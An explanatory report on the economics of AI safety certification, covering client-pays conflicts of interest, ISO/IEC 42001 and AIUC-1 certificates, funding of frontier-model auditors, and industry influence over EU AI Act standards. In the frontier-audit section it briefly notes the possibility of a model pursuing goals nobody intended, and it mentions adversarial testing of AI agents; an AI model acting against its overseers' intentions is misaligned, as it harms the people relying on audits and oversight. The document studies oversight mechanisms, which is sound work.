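# AI safety certification and the risk that it becomes a business of selling certificates

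## What AI safety certification is and who takes part

In AI safety certification, an outside body examines an AI system, or the company behind it, and states in writing that it meets a published set of requirements. Other industries have relied on certification for decades. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) gives as examples the US EnergyStar label for efficient appliances and the ISO 9001 certificate for quality management in supply chains. The practice is new in AI, where companies that sell AI tools to other businesses have begun to buy certificates to show to their customers. Three US states have laid the groundwork for outside audits of the most capable models, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White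 House to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

In much AI safety certification, the company being examined (the client) chooses and pays its examiner (the assessor). This client-pays model raises the question of how much others can learn from such a certificate.

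### Why an outsider's statement has value

The company that built an AI system knows how it trained the system, what tests it ran and which problems it left unfixed. Most of its customers do not, and the public knows even less. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. Cihon and colleagues divide the resulting trouble into a selection problem (buyers cannot tell good suppliers from bad ones) and a monitoring problem (after signing, buyers cannot tell whether the supplier keeps its promises). Both problems let suppliers charge for qualities their products lack. They also put careful developers at a disadvantage, because a developer that spends heavily on safety has higher costs than a rival that makes the same claims and does less, and customers cannot tell the two apart.

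AI safety certification deals with two kinds of hidden quality, credence attributes and Potemkin attributes. People can detect credence attributes only through many observations or at great expense. A rejected job applicant cannot tell from one letter whether the screening software is biased, but an organisation that collects thousands of decisions can. No one can detect Potemkin attributes from outside the company, because the evidence is inside it. Examples are whether staff tested the system rigorously before release and how well they guard it against theft. A certifier can collect the data needed to assess credence attributes and go inside the company to assess Potemkin attributes. If its findings are accurate, careful companies get credit and careless ones risk exposure, so the prospect of an examination may change how companies behave.

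The argument depends on certificates being accurate, and Cihon and colleagues describe two ways a scheme can fail. In "symbol-substance decoupling", a client gets the certificate without meeting the requirements (a false positive), or meets them and does not get it. In "means-ends decoupling", the client meets every requirement, but the requirements do little to serve the scheme's purpose. An honest assessor can prevent the first failure but can do little about the second, because the fault is in the standard.

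Neither failure is inevitable. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, in which certification was correlated with real environmental practices, and those practices with better environmental performance. These correlations may partly reflect which firms apply, since some studies also found that richer firms adopt certified practices more thoroughly. The same literature supports repeated rather than single examinations, assessors who collect their own evidence, and serious consequences for failing.

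### The vocabulary of checking

The standard definitions come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It classifies checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, a company examines itself or its own product. In a second-party check, a customer or someone acting for users does the examining, as when a bank inspects its software supplier. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a regulator that enforces product law on consumers' behalf also performs second-party checks. In a third-party check, the examining body is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user in the thing examined. If a company hires a consultant to run its internal audit but controls the work, the audit is still a first-party check.

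ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, which can be understood as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. The definition of a third party requires independence but does not mention payment. An assessor that nobody controls can therefore count as a third party and still have a financial reason to prefer one answer. Much of the dispute over AI certification is about assessors that are independent in this sense but may not be impartial.

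Other terms describe the work itself, and evaluation is the broadest of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot a thousand dangerous questions and counts the harmful answers has evaluated it, even without setting a pass mark. An audit needs requirements set in advance, and the auditor gathers evidence and judges how far the client meets them.

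Attestation follows the examination and means issuing a statement that the client has fulfilled the requirements. The statement is called a declaration when a company attests to its own conformity and a certification when a third party does so. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent, so an accreditor does not judge AI products. Buyers may overlook ISO/IEC's caution that a statement of conformity gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself.

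*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes licensing as mandatory certification before release. A company can sell its system without a voluntary certificate, but not without a required licence. NTIA also records the fear that licensing would protect large established firms, which can bear the cost and delay more easily than newcomers.

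### From the standard to the certificate on the wall

Larkfield, an invented company, sells software that ranks job applicants. A bank wants to buy it but asks all its AI suppliers for a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how well its product performs. Experts from industry and other organisations draft such standards, largely at their employers' expense, and the standards bodies publish and sell them. Larkfield buys a copy, but it has to get the certificate elsewhere because ISO doesn't issue certificates. ISO also forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification.

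Larkfield's staff read the standard and find they lack half the paperwork. They hire a consultant, who drafts the missing policies, trains the managers and runs a practice audit. Larkfield pays the consultant, whose work still counts as first-party.

Larkfield next chooses an assessor. ISO advises companies to compare several certification bodies and check whether each follows the relevant international standard for certifiers and is accredited. But it says accreditation is not compulsory, and a body without it may still be reputable. ISO's *How to become a certification body* also lets certifiers decide whether to seek accreditation. Larkfield collects three quotations and signs with one firm, which does not have to be the strictest.

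The assessor follows a scheme, which is a set of rules for what to examine, which requirements to apply and what method to use. The scheme owner maintains these rules and can be a government authority, a trade association or the assessor itself. If the owner is a separate body, it may charge for the use of its scheme or mark. The assessor reads Larkfield's documents, interviews staff and samples records, then reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate. Larkfield pays for the work, and under a sound contract the audit fee is the same whether it passes or fails. However, only a client that passes will need the follow-up visits, called surveillance, that keep a certificate valid. The assessor can suspend or withdraw the certificate if Larkfield stops meeting the requirements.

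An accreditor oversees the assessors and charges those it accredits. Each country usually has one. Britain's national accreditation service, UKAS, has been developing accreditation for firms that certify compliance with ISO/IEC 42001. An international association, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, links the national accreditors so that a certificate from one country is recognized in another.

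Larkfield sends a copy of its certificate to the bank, which can check it in an online database. The bank then buys the software. It doesn't pay the assessor directly, although the price of the software presumably includes some of the cost of the assessment.

No regulator has been involved so far, because Larkfield acted to win a customer. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, draws on conversations with experts in several industries. It found that regulation drives certification in aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices, while companies elsewhere seek it for competitive advantage. A regulator can require a certificate, set rules for those who issue it, or accept it as evidence of compliance. American lawmakers are now debating versions of all three for AI, and the Center for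 Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives an overview.

### Ordinary business AI and frontier developers

Larkfield, like most companies that sell AI products, builds on a model that another company trained. Auditing that other company, a frontier developer, is a separate task. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices, with deep access to non-public information. Their proposal does not cover firms such as Larkfield.

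The first difference is the stakes. A faulty ranking tool can treat thousands of applicants unfairly, which is a serious but limited harm. Auditors of a frontier developer have to consider whether criminals or states could use its models for cyberattacks or weapons, whether someone could steal a model, and whether a model might pursue goals that nobody intended. Some of these dangers arise even when the developer uses a model only internally, so auditors who examined only the public product would miss them.

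Business AI and frontier AI also differ in who assesses them. For business AI, the Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) found that firms ranging from small local ones to multinationals already certify complex information technology, and that AI certification could build on this trade. At the end of 2025, frontier assessment depended on a handful of specialised non-profits and government institutes, which Brundage and colleagues estimate probably had a few hundred full-time staff between them. METR, one of the best known of the non-profits, had between 21 and 50. Large consultancies have since entered the field. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as the first firm to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the arrangement over five years, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent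 evaluator* (2026).

Business AI certification and frontier AI auditing are both immature, though the first is further along. Business AI has a published standard and active accreditors, but the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the British technology ministry, still lists quality, skills and access to information among the market's difficulties. Frontier audits usually produce a report with findings and reservations rather than a certificate. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that there was still no standard for what a rigorous frontier audit involves. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best practice of early 2026, and they judged that nobody then had the technical and organisational means to reach the top two.

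Both have the same payment problem. Accenture is already the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool, and Anthropic pays it directly. Anthropic said in the announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source exists yet. The same day, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results.

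Weak frontier audits would also matter for Larkfield. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too.

### The central worry and the case for paid certifiers

Set out by income, Larkfield's certificate looks like this:

| Party | Who pays it | What it stands to lose if Larkfield is refused |
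|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Companies that buy the standard | Future sales, if the certificate gets a name for being out of reach |
| Consultant | Larkfield | A satisfied client and a reference |
| Assessor | Larkfield | Surveillance fees, and perhaps the client, to a rival |
| Scheme owner | The assessor or Larkfield, where the scheme carries a charge | The fee for the mark |
| Accreditor | The assessor | Income, if the assessors it accredits lose business |
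| Buyer (the bank) | No one | Time, and a document to point to if the software later causes harm |
| Regulator | The public purse | No revenue |

The worry is that everyone who earns money from the certificate can earn more by issuing it than by refusing it. Even the bank, which has the most to fear from bad software, can use a certificate it does not fully believe, because the document helps to show that the bank took reasonable care. None of this requires anyone to be corrupt. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they judge, a conscious or unconscious bias towards the client can reduce the audit to "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. The table lists these motives but does not show that assessors act on them.

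Defenders of paid certification point out that frontier AI systems change quickly and that most governments struggle to hire and keep people who understand them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want private organisations to do most of the auditing, which they say also keeps power over AI from concentrating in one institution. Fees sustain these organisations. The Certification Working Group observed that certifiers have to spend heavily on tools, training and certification schemes before they have any clients, and will do so only if they expect a return.

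Reputation is the other half of the defence. A certifier sells credibility, and it will soon lose it if it approves anything. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, is the usual example. Companies pay for its mark because people avoid products that lack a trusted one. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) extend this reasoning to insurers, investors and large purchasers, all of whom lose money when they misjudge a risk and so have reason to reward honest information. They do not claim that markets are enough by themselves, and neither do Brundage and colleagues, who favour a system "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen".

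Concern for its reputation keeps an assessor careful only to the extent that people find out when its certificates are wrong. A fire in a certified appliance is easy to notice, but poor testing inside an AI company may go undetected for years. The quality of that testing is a Potemkin attribute, the kind for which buyers need a certifier. People may also blame the wrong companies. After the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, which Brundage and colleagues cite as a failure of a safety system, distrust spread across companies and lasted for years. In such a market, a careless certifier suffers only part of the damage to reputations that it causes, and its careful competitors suffer some of the rest.

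## How the AI certification market makes its money

Most companies that buy an AI certificate want it to help them sell. Large firms question their suppliers about security before signing a contract, and many now ask about AI too. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security, recommends one AI certificate to companies whose customers or purchasing departments press them to show how they govern AI. Assessors also advertise certificates as a way to win business. *AI Accuracy*, a sales page from the American accounting firm Sensiba, promises that an outside report on an AI product will "shorten sales cycles". Bureau Veritas, one of the world's largest certifiers, offers "competitive differentiation" in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.

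A client that needs the certificate only to close a sale benefits as much from a superficial examination as from a thorough one, as long as its customer accepts the certificate. It has good reason, then, to look for the quickest and cheapest assessor. Speed can matter more than price. Suppose the bank's contract would bring Larkfield, the invented maker of hiring software, $40,000 a month. An assessor that takes two months longer than its rival costs Larkfield $80,000 in lost income, so Larkfield would do better to pay the fast assessor $25,000 than to use the slow one for free. The bank's purchasing officer may not object if her checklist requires only that the supplier hold a certificate.

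Some customers look beyond the certificate. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to check which product and model version an audit covered and to ask for the latest test results. When customers ask such questions, a certificate based on a superficial audit loses some of its commercial value, and an assessor that did careful work can charge for it.

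### Certification and surveillance fees

Few certifiers publish their prices. GSD Council, which sells courses to would-be auditors and so gains from interest in certification, offers this breakdown for ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026:

| Item | Price range | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Outside analysis of gaps (3–4 weeks) | $8,000–20,000 | Consultant |
| Writing policies, adding controls, training staff (3–9 months) | $15,000–80,000 | Mostly the client's own staff, as working time |
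| Two-stage audit | $8,000–25,000 | Assessor |

GSD Council puts the total cost at $25,000 to $150,000. On these figures, the consultant who looks for gaps in Larkfield's paperwork earns about as much as the assessor who later judges it, and Larkfield's own staff time may cost more than both.

The audit fee for ISO 42001 certification covers two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The assessor first reads the documents and checks the design of the management system, then checks whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, subject to yearly surveillance audits, so the certifier can keep collecting fees from the client throughout that period.

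The number of companies that have bought an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is harder to establish. ISO's annual survey is the usual source for such counts, but GlobalSTD's summary of the results, *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), lists 16 standards without including ISO/IEC 42001. It gives 1,474,118 certificates for the quality standard ISO 9001 and 96,709 for the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001. The ISO/IEC 27001 figure gives some idea of how large the market for AI certificates could become, since many of the same firms certify both standards and many of the same customers ask for both.

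Accreditation for AI certifiers is recent. ANAB, an American accreditor, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, which received its own the following May. The first went to Schellman, a security and compliance audit firm. Other firms have prepared sales pages before gaining accreditation. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* describes the firm's process for certifying clients, under a notice that the firm is not yet accredited to do so and that any certificate it issued under the scheme would not count as accredited. A client in a hurry, or a customer who sees only the certificate, could overlook the difference.

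### Preparation, software and training

Consultants sell clients a pass, or at least a good chance of one. One consultancy, The Trust Architects, offers to take a company from first meeting to finished AIUC-1 audit in 90 days. AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, such as issuing refunds or editing code. In the first month, the firm's staff write policies and set up evidence collection. By day 60 they run a mock audit and help select the auditor, and they later join the client in the audit interviews. AI drafts much of the material and experts review it. The firm quotes a satisfied customer, the technology chief of a Brazilian finance company, on the client's part in the work: "We touched it for sign-off and stakeholder review."

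Such help can be useful, since a ten-person company has no compliance department and a consultant may install security measures that the company would not have managed alone. But an assessor reads policies and interviews managers to learn how the company works, and in this arrangement much of what the assessor sees comes from the consultant. The consultant also has a say in choosing the assessor. An audit firm that gets many clients from one consultancy might hesitate to fail those clients and risk losing the referrals.

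The Trust Architects builds its clients' policies and evidence into Vanta, one of several compliance-software products. These products connect to a company's cloud accounts and staff records, check settings against the requirements of a standard, and store the results for the auditor. The vendors charge by subscription. Once a company has connected its systems, it can reuse much of the evidence for a second or third certificate, so vendors can sell support for each new standard at little extra cost to themselves. Automatic collection can improve an audit, because software can check every laptop where a human auditor would sample twenty. It can also produce evidence that nobody reads, and the vendor charges the same subscription in both cases.

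Training and documents bring in smaller sums. ISO (2025) charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006, its requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns the SOC family of reports, in which accountants examine the controls of companies that provide services to others. SOC 2, the report software customers request most often, covers security. AICPA charged between $1,535 and $2,135 for a two-day online course on SOC work in October 2026, and it sells *Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2025), a guide for auditors, for $100 to $125. Course providers profit when a standard becomes popular, but their income doesn't depend on how strictly assessors apply it.

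### AIUC: one company with a standard, a test and an insurance policy

Most of these businesses occupy one place in the chain, but the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) occupies several. It launched publicly in July 2025, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* It raised its first $15 million from a group that was led by the technology investor Nat Friedman and included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard, which the law firm Orrick helped to develop. In Orrick's interview *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, explained that companies that make AI agents need to win their customers' confidence, and that AIUC sells them a certificate and an insurance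 policy to help them do so.

Kvist and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani gave more detail in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC. The company that builds the agent pays by the year. AIUC first compares the agent with the standard, which can take less than a day, and then quotes a price. Kvist agreed with the host's guess that prices start in five figures and run into six. Prices rise with the number of ways the agent could go wrong and with the size of the client, because larger companies earn more from certification. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC tests the agent every quarter.

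AIUC has also tried certifying an agent as installed for one customer, such as a bank's telephone assistant loaded with the bank's own policies. Kvist said suppliers will pay for this "because it's going to unlock a contract". This kind of certification also serves the customer, since the bank learns how the agent behaves in the setting where it will use it.

AIUC is a managing general agent, a firm that designs policies, prices the risk and arranges cover on behalf of a licensed insurer, which pays the claims. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, names Beazley as one such insurer. Coverager puts the maximum cover at $50 million. AIUC's insurance earnings depend on the insurer's profit on the policies. Dattani said that after large losses AIUC would receive much less, or nothing. AIUC has at least one competitor in insurance. *Armilla AI*, by Lloyd's,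 describes a Canadian managing general agent, founded in 2020, that deals only in AI liability.

AIUC's founders argue from history that insurance will keep the company's certification honest. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin set up a fire insurance company in Philadelphia. It lost money whenever an insured house burned, so it wrote rules for safer building and sent inspectors to check that owners followed them. When electricity brought new fires at the end of the nineteenth century, insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical goods. In both cases the people who paid for accidents also paid for the standard and the inspection. Kvist contrasts this with Moody's, the credit-rating agency, which had only its reputation to lose when bonds it had rated highly went bad in 2008. If AIUC certifies dangerous agents, he argues, claims will reduce its income and insurers will stop working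 with it.

Dattani adds that an insurer has reason to avoid pointless requirements too, because a company that finds the rules too burdensome won't buy the policy. The tests also help insurers set prices. Insurers usually rely on records of past losses, which hardly exist for AI agents. AIUC can instead attack an agent thousands of times and give the insurer the failure rate.

Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificate leads to. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier answers to an outside accreditor such as ANAB, whereas AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority. Zeltser cites security researcher Zack Korman's view that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser himself compares the arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took their fees from the companies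 whose bonds they rated.

Mindgard identifies a weakness in the founders' reply. A traditional insurer bears the whole loss on a bad risk, but AIUC stands to lose commission. Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC has 40 insured clients, each of which brings in $100,000 a year in certification fees and, when losses are low, $30,000 in commission, for a total commission of $1.2 million. One client has a weak agent, with a 1 in 20 chance each year of a claim large enough to wipe out all the commission. Certifying that client brings in $130,000 and costs, on average, $60,000 (a twentieth of $1.2 million), so AIUC comes out $70,000 ahead. Refusing the client would make AIUC more money only if the chance of such a claim were above about 11%.

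The result changes if a large claim would also drive the insurers away, as Kvist expects. If the whole business is worth $10 million, the same 1 in 20 chance of losing it is an expected loss of $500,000, and AIUC should refuse. So the strength of the incentive depends on how insurers respond to a big loss. Insurers expect some large claims, and one that dropped its agent after each of them would struggle to stay in the trade. It would be more likely to drop the agent if the claim revealed careless testing.

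The incentive disappears if the client buys a certificate but no insurance. AIUC then collects its fee and risks only its reputation, like any other assessor. Dattani thinks that nearly every valuable use of AI needs outside testing, but that low-risk uses may not need insurance. Some harms also don't lead to claims. Dattani said that companies are writing off many small AI losses, which insurers may never see. Someone who doesn't know that an AI agent treated her unfairly won't sue, so the harm won't reduce AIUC's commission. Insurance gives AIUC a motive for care that an ordinary assessor lacks, and that motive is strongest for large, visible losses to paying customers.

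### Auditors, badges and the accountants' institute

Schellman, AIUC's first outside auditor, collects the evidence on policies and controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. In February 2026, only one firm could do these audits, according to a consultancy's listing on the marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Coalfire (2026) announced a provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba (2026) announced a full one in November. More auditors add capacity, but because clients pick their own auditor, they also give a client who wants an easy audit more firms to choose from. Zeltser warns that promises of "fast and easy" work have already damaged the credibility of SOC reports. AIUC could withdraw accreditation from lax auditors, but it would then have fewer firms bringing in business.

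The process is already quick. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, cites two timetables from AIUC in *AIUC-1 Certification*, one of four to eight weeks and another of five to ten. According to the AWS listing, auditors may not prepare the clients they audit. But Dattani said AIUC itself helped its smallest client, which had two or three employees, put the required security measures in place and fix the problems AIUC's tests had found. Although the client benefited from AIUC's expertise, this meant AIUC was partly judging its own work.

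Certified companies advertise the result. Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, reported that BlackLine had announced itself as the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate. CFO Dive reported that KPMG was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to earn it, and that the KPMG product had gone through more than 900 technical tests without revealing a critical or major weakness. That is far more than a review of documents, but readers can't judge what the clean result means without knowing how hard the tests were. Since June 2026, certified companies have also been able to display an AIUC-1 badge in the public registry of the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), where customers look up suppliers. The Alliance is a technical contributor to the standard.

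In October 2026 AIUC joined with a much larger partner, the accountants' institute AICPA, to offer a certification that the two describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy, the institute's own magazine, expects the full launch in early 2027.

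AIUC gets access to a profession that software customers already know from SOC 2, and accountants get a new service to sell. The institute was already working toward this in July 2025, when it published a joint paper with its Canadian counterpart on accountants' potential role in AI assurance. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) called the profession "uniquely positioned" for the work. PwC already sells AI assurance and describes its service as first to market.

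The partnership may also improve the checking. Accountants work under a professional code with rules on independence, which a startup's own accreditation scheme cannot easily match. But the code still lets them take fees from the companies they examine, and AIUC's combination of roles may still be a problem for the new product. Whether the checking improves will depend largely on which partner sets the requirements and who can discipline an accountant who applies them carelessly.

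### Assurance as an industry to grow

The British government has treated this market as a source of economic growth as well as a safeguard. According to the ministerial foreword to DSIT's September 2025 roadmap, the country's AI assurance market has more than 524 companies, which contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024, or just under £2 million each. Gross value added is roughly the value of what the firms produce minus what they buy in from others. The foreword says the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the wider adoption of AI come down. Reaching that figure would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years.

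These figures give little information about independent checking. DSIT notes that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market, so most of the 524 companies do something else. The large forecast mainly covers how much AI British companies will use and how much they will spend on gaining confidence in it.

DSIT sees no conflict between helping the economy and protecting the public. In its view, assurance protects the public by showing that AI systems work as intended, and this gives companies the confidence to buy them, which helps the economy. That holds if the assurance is accurate. But a ministry can measure growth every year by counting firms and revenue, and it has no comparable figure for bad systems that assessors turned away. Lenient assessors add as much to the total as strict ones, and may add more if they attract more clients. The official website now labels the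 roadmap as a paper of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, which has since left office.

### Who pays the evaluators of frontier models

Frontier developers hire evaluators to satisfy governments, the public and their own staff, and mostly do not need a certificate to satisfy purchasing departments. Spending on these evaluators has grown quickly. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes a commercial industry forming around the outside evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have brought in, funded by the companies being evaluated. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is one example.

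Some non-profits have tried to stay out of this market. AVERI, the institute led by Miles Brundage that argues for frontier AI audits, does not plan to carry them out itself. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that it had raised $7.5 million from donors including foundations, individuals, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. AIUC, which sells AI audits, also donated, so it has helped to fund the case for requiring them.

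METR relies on donations. In 2025 it stated that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although OpenAI and Anthropic had given it free access to models and computing credits. These gifts cost the developers comparatively little but are valuable to a small organisation that runs expensive tests. A developer that disliked METR's findings could withdraw the access METR needs for its next evaluation, though it could not cut the salaries of METR's staff.

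## Who writes the standards and who gains from them

Even a strict assessor cannot make up for a weak standard, so the value of a certificate also depends on who writes the requirements.

Two standards committees matter most for AI. ISO and IEC jointly run the international one, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, set up the European one, JTC 21, in June 2021, and the EU's AI Act gives its work legal weight.

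### How a standard is made

To take part in either committee, a company, university or charity must first join a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, AFNOR in France or BSI in Britain, and usually pay it a membership fee. The national body runs a "mirror committee", which settles the country's position and sends experts to the meetings. The experts or their employers typically pay for travel and hotels, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office.

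In SC 42, a national body proposes a project and a working group drafts the text. An editor maintains the draft, and a convenor leads the group and decides when it has reached consensus. Consensus means that nobody sustains a serious objection, even if some members disagree. The draft then goes to the national bodies for comments and votes. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

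JTC 21 works in much the same way, but a harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission and ends with a Commission review. The Commission made its AI request in 2023 and amended it in 2025. Experts in five working groups write the drafts, and at this stage they represent themselves and their employers, not their countries. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote.

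In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened this procedure because the AI standards were late. If the enquiry result is positive, they can publish without a formal vote. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which calls the measure exceptional and temporary. Someone who spots a weak clause during the enquiry may therefore be too late to change the first version that companies use.

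EU law also gives a place, but no vote, to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. The EU pays them grants that average from €366,000 a year for the trade unions' confederation, ETUC, to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The grants cover all their work on standards, not just AI. The organisations have no automatic seat in the international committees, where much of the text originates. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones.

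### How the AI Act uses the standards

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Many of these duties are broad. For example, a provider must reduce its system's risks to an "acceptable" level, but the Act gives no figure for that level. Lawmakers left such details to the standards.

When JTC 21 finishes a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat it as meeting the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The standard is voluntary, but a company that uses another method must itself prove that the method satisfies the law, so most will probably follow the standard.

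If Larkfield sold its hiring software in Europe, the software would count as high-risk, but Larkfield could do the required check itself. It would review its own quality system and technical documents, declare that the software conforms and attach the CE mark. The Act requires an outside assessor (a notified body) mainly for biometric systems and for AI in products, such as many medical devices, that already need one under their own safety laws. Even a biometric provider can check itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards. The Act's preamble gives certifiers' limited experience with this kind of AI as the reason for allowing self-assessment in an initial phase. Corporate Europe Observatory describes self-assessment as a win for industry lobbying.

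The wording of the standards matters more under self-assessment, because a company that wants to sell its product decides for itself whether it has complied with a vague clause.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly.

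Only one of the main standards, EN 18286 on quality management, is finished. It has given a presumption of conformity since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Other drafts, including CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry in May. The expected publication dates below come from the entries *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* in the catalogue of iTeh Standards, a standards shop.

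| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded step | Expected publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal, October 2026 | Published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry, May 2026 | Not given |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry, May 2026 | January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (automatic record-keeping) | Enquiry, May 2026 | May 2027 |

The logging standard would appear about six months before the first deadline, and the Commission would still have to review it.

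The preamble to the amending law gives the late standards as one reason for the postponement. Companies that dislike the duties therefore gain from slow drafting, at least for a while. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large technology companies of deliberately causing delay, and a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 did hold up the quality-management standard by more than a year. The interviewees offered no direct evidence of intent, and delay also hurts companies that want to know what the law will require.

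### Who sits on the committees

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others who appeared in colleagues' posts or conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

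The method may overstate the share of companies and consultancies. The Commission, which can see the register, counted more than 200 experts. If the true number was 200 and everyone the search missed came from outside industry, the share would fall to 39%. According to the study, there is no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. But consultants have a reason to mention it, since membership helps them find clients.

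National membership lists are better evidence because they do not depend on what people choose to post. Industry holds more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Only two of the 89 members of the British committee come from civil society.

The European Commission has given two different accounts of JTC 21's membership. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry had the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. Thirteen months later, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that more than half the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities and universities. That figure comes from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman doesn't give the number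 of people who answered or define "independent". If the term includes self-employed consultants, some of the experts counted as independent may be people whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted as industry.

Head counts also don't show how active people are. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. Another expert reported seeing participants from seven countries support the same view: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. A delegation head has to present the position the national committee agreed on, but can influence how the committee reaches it.

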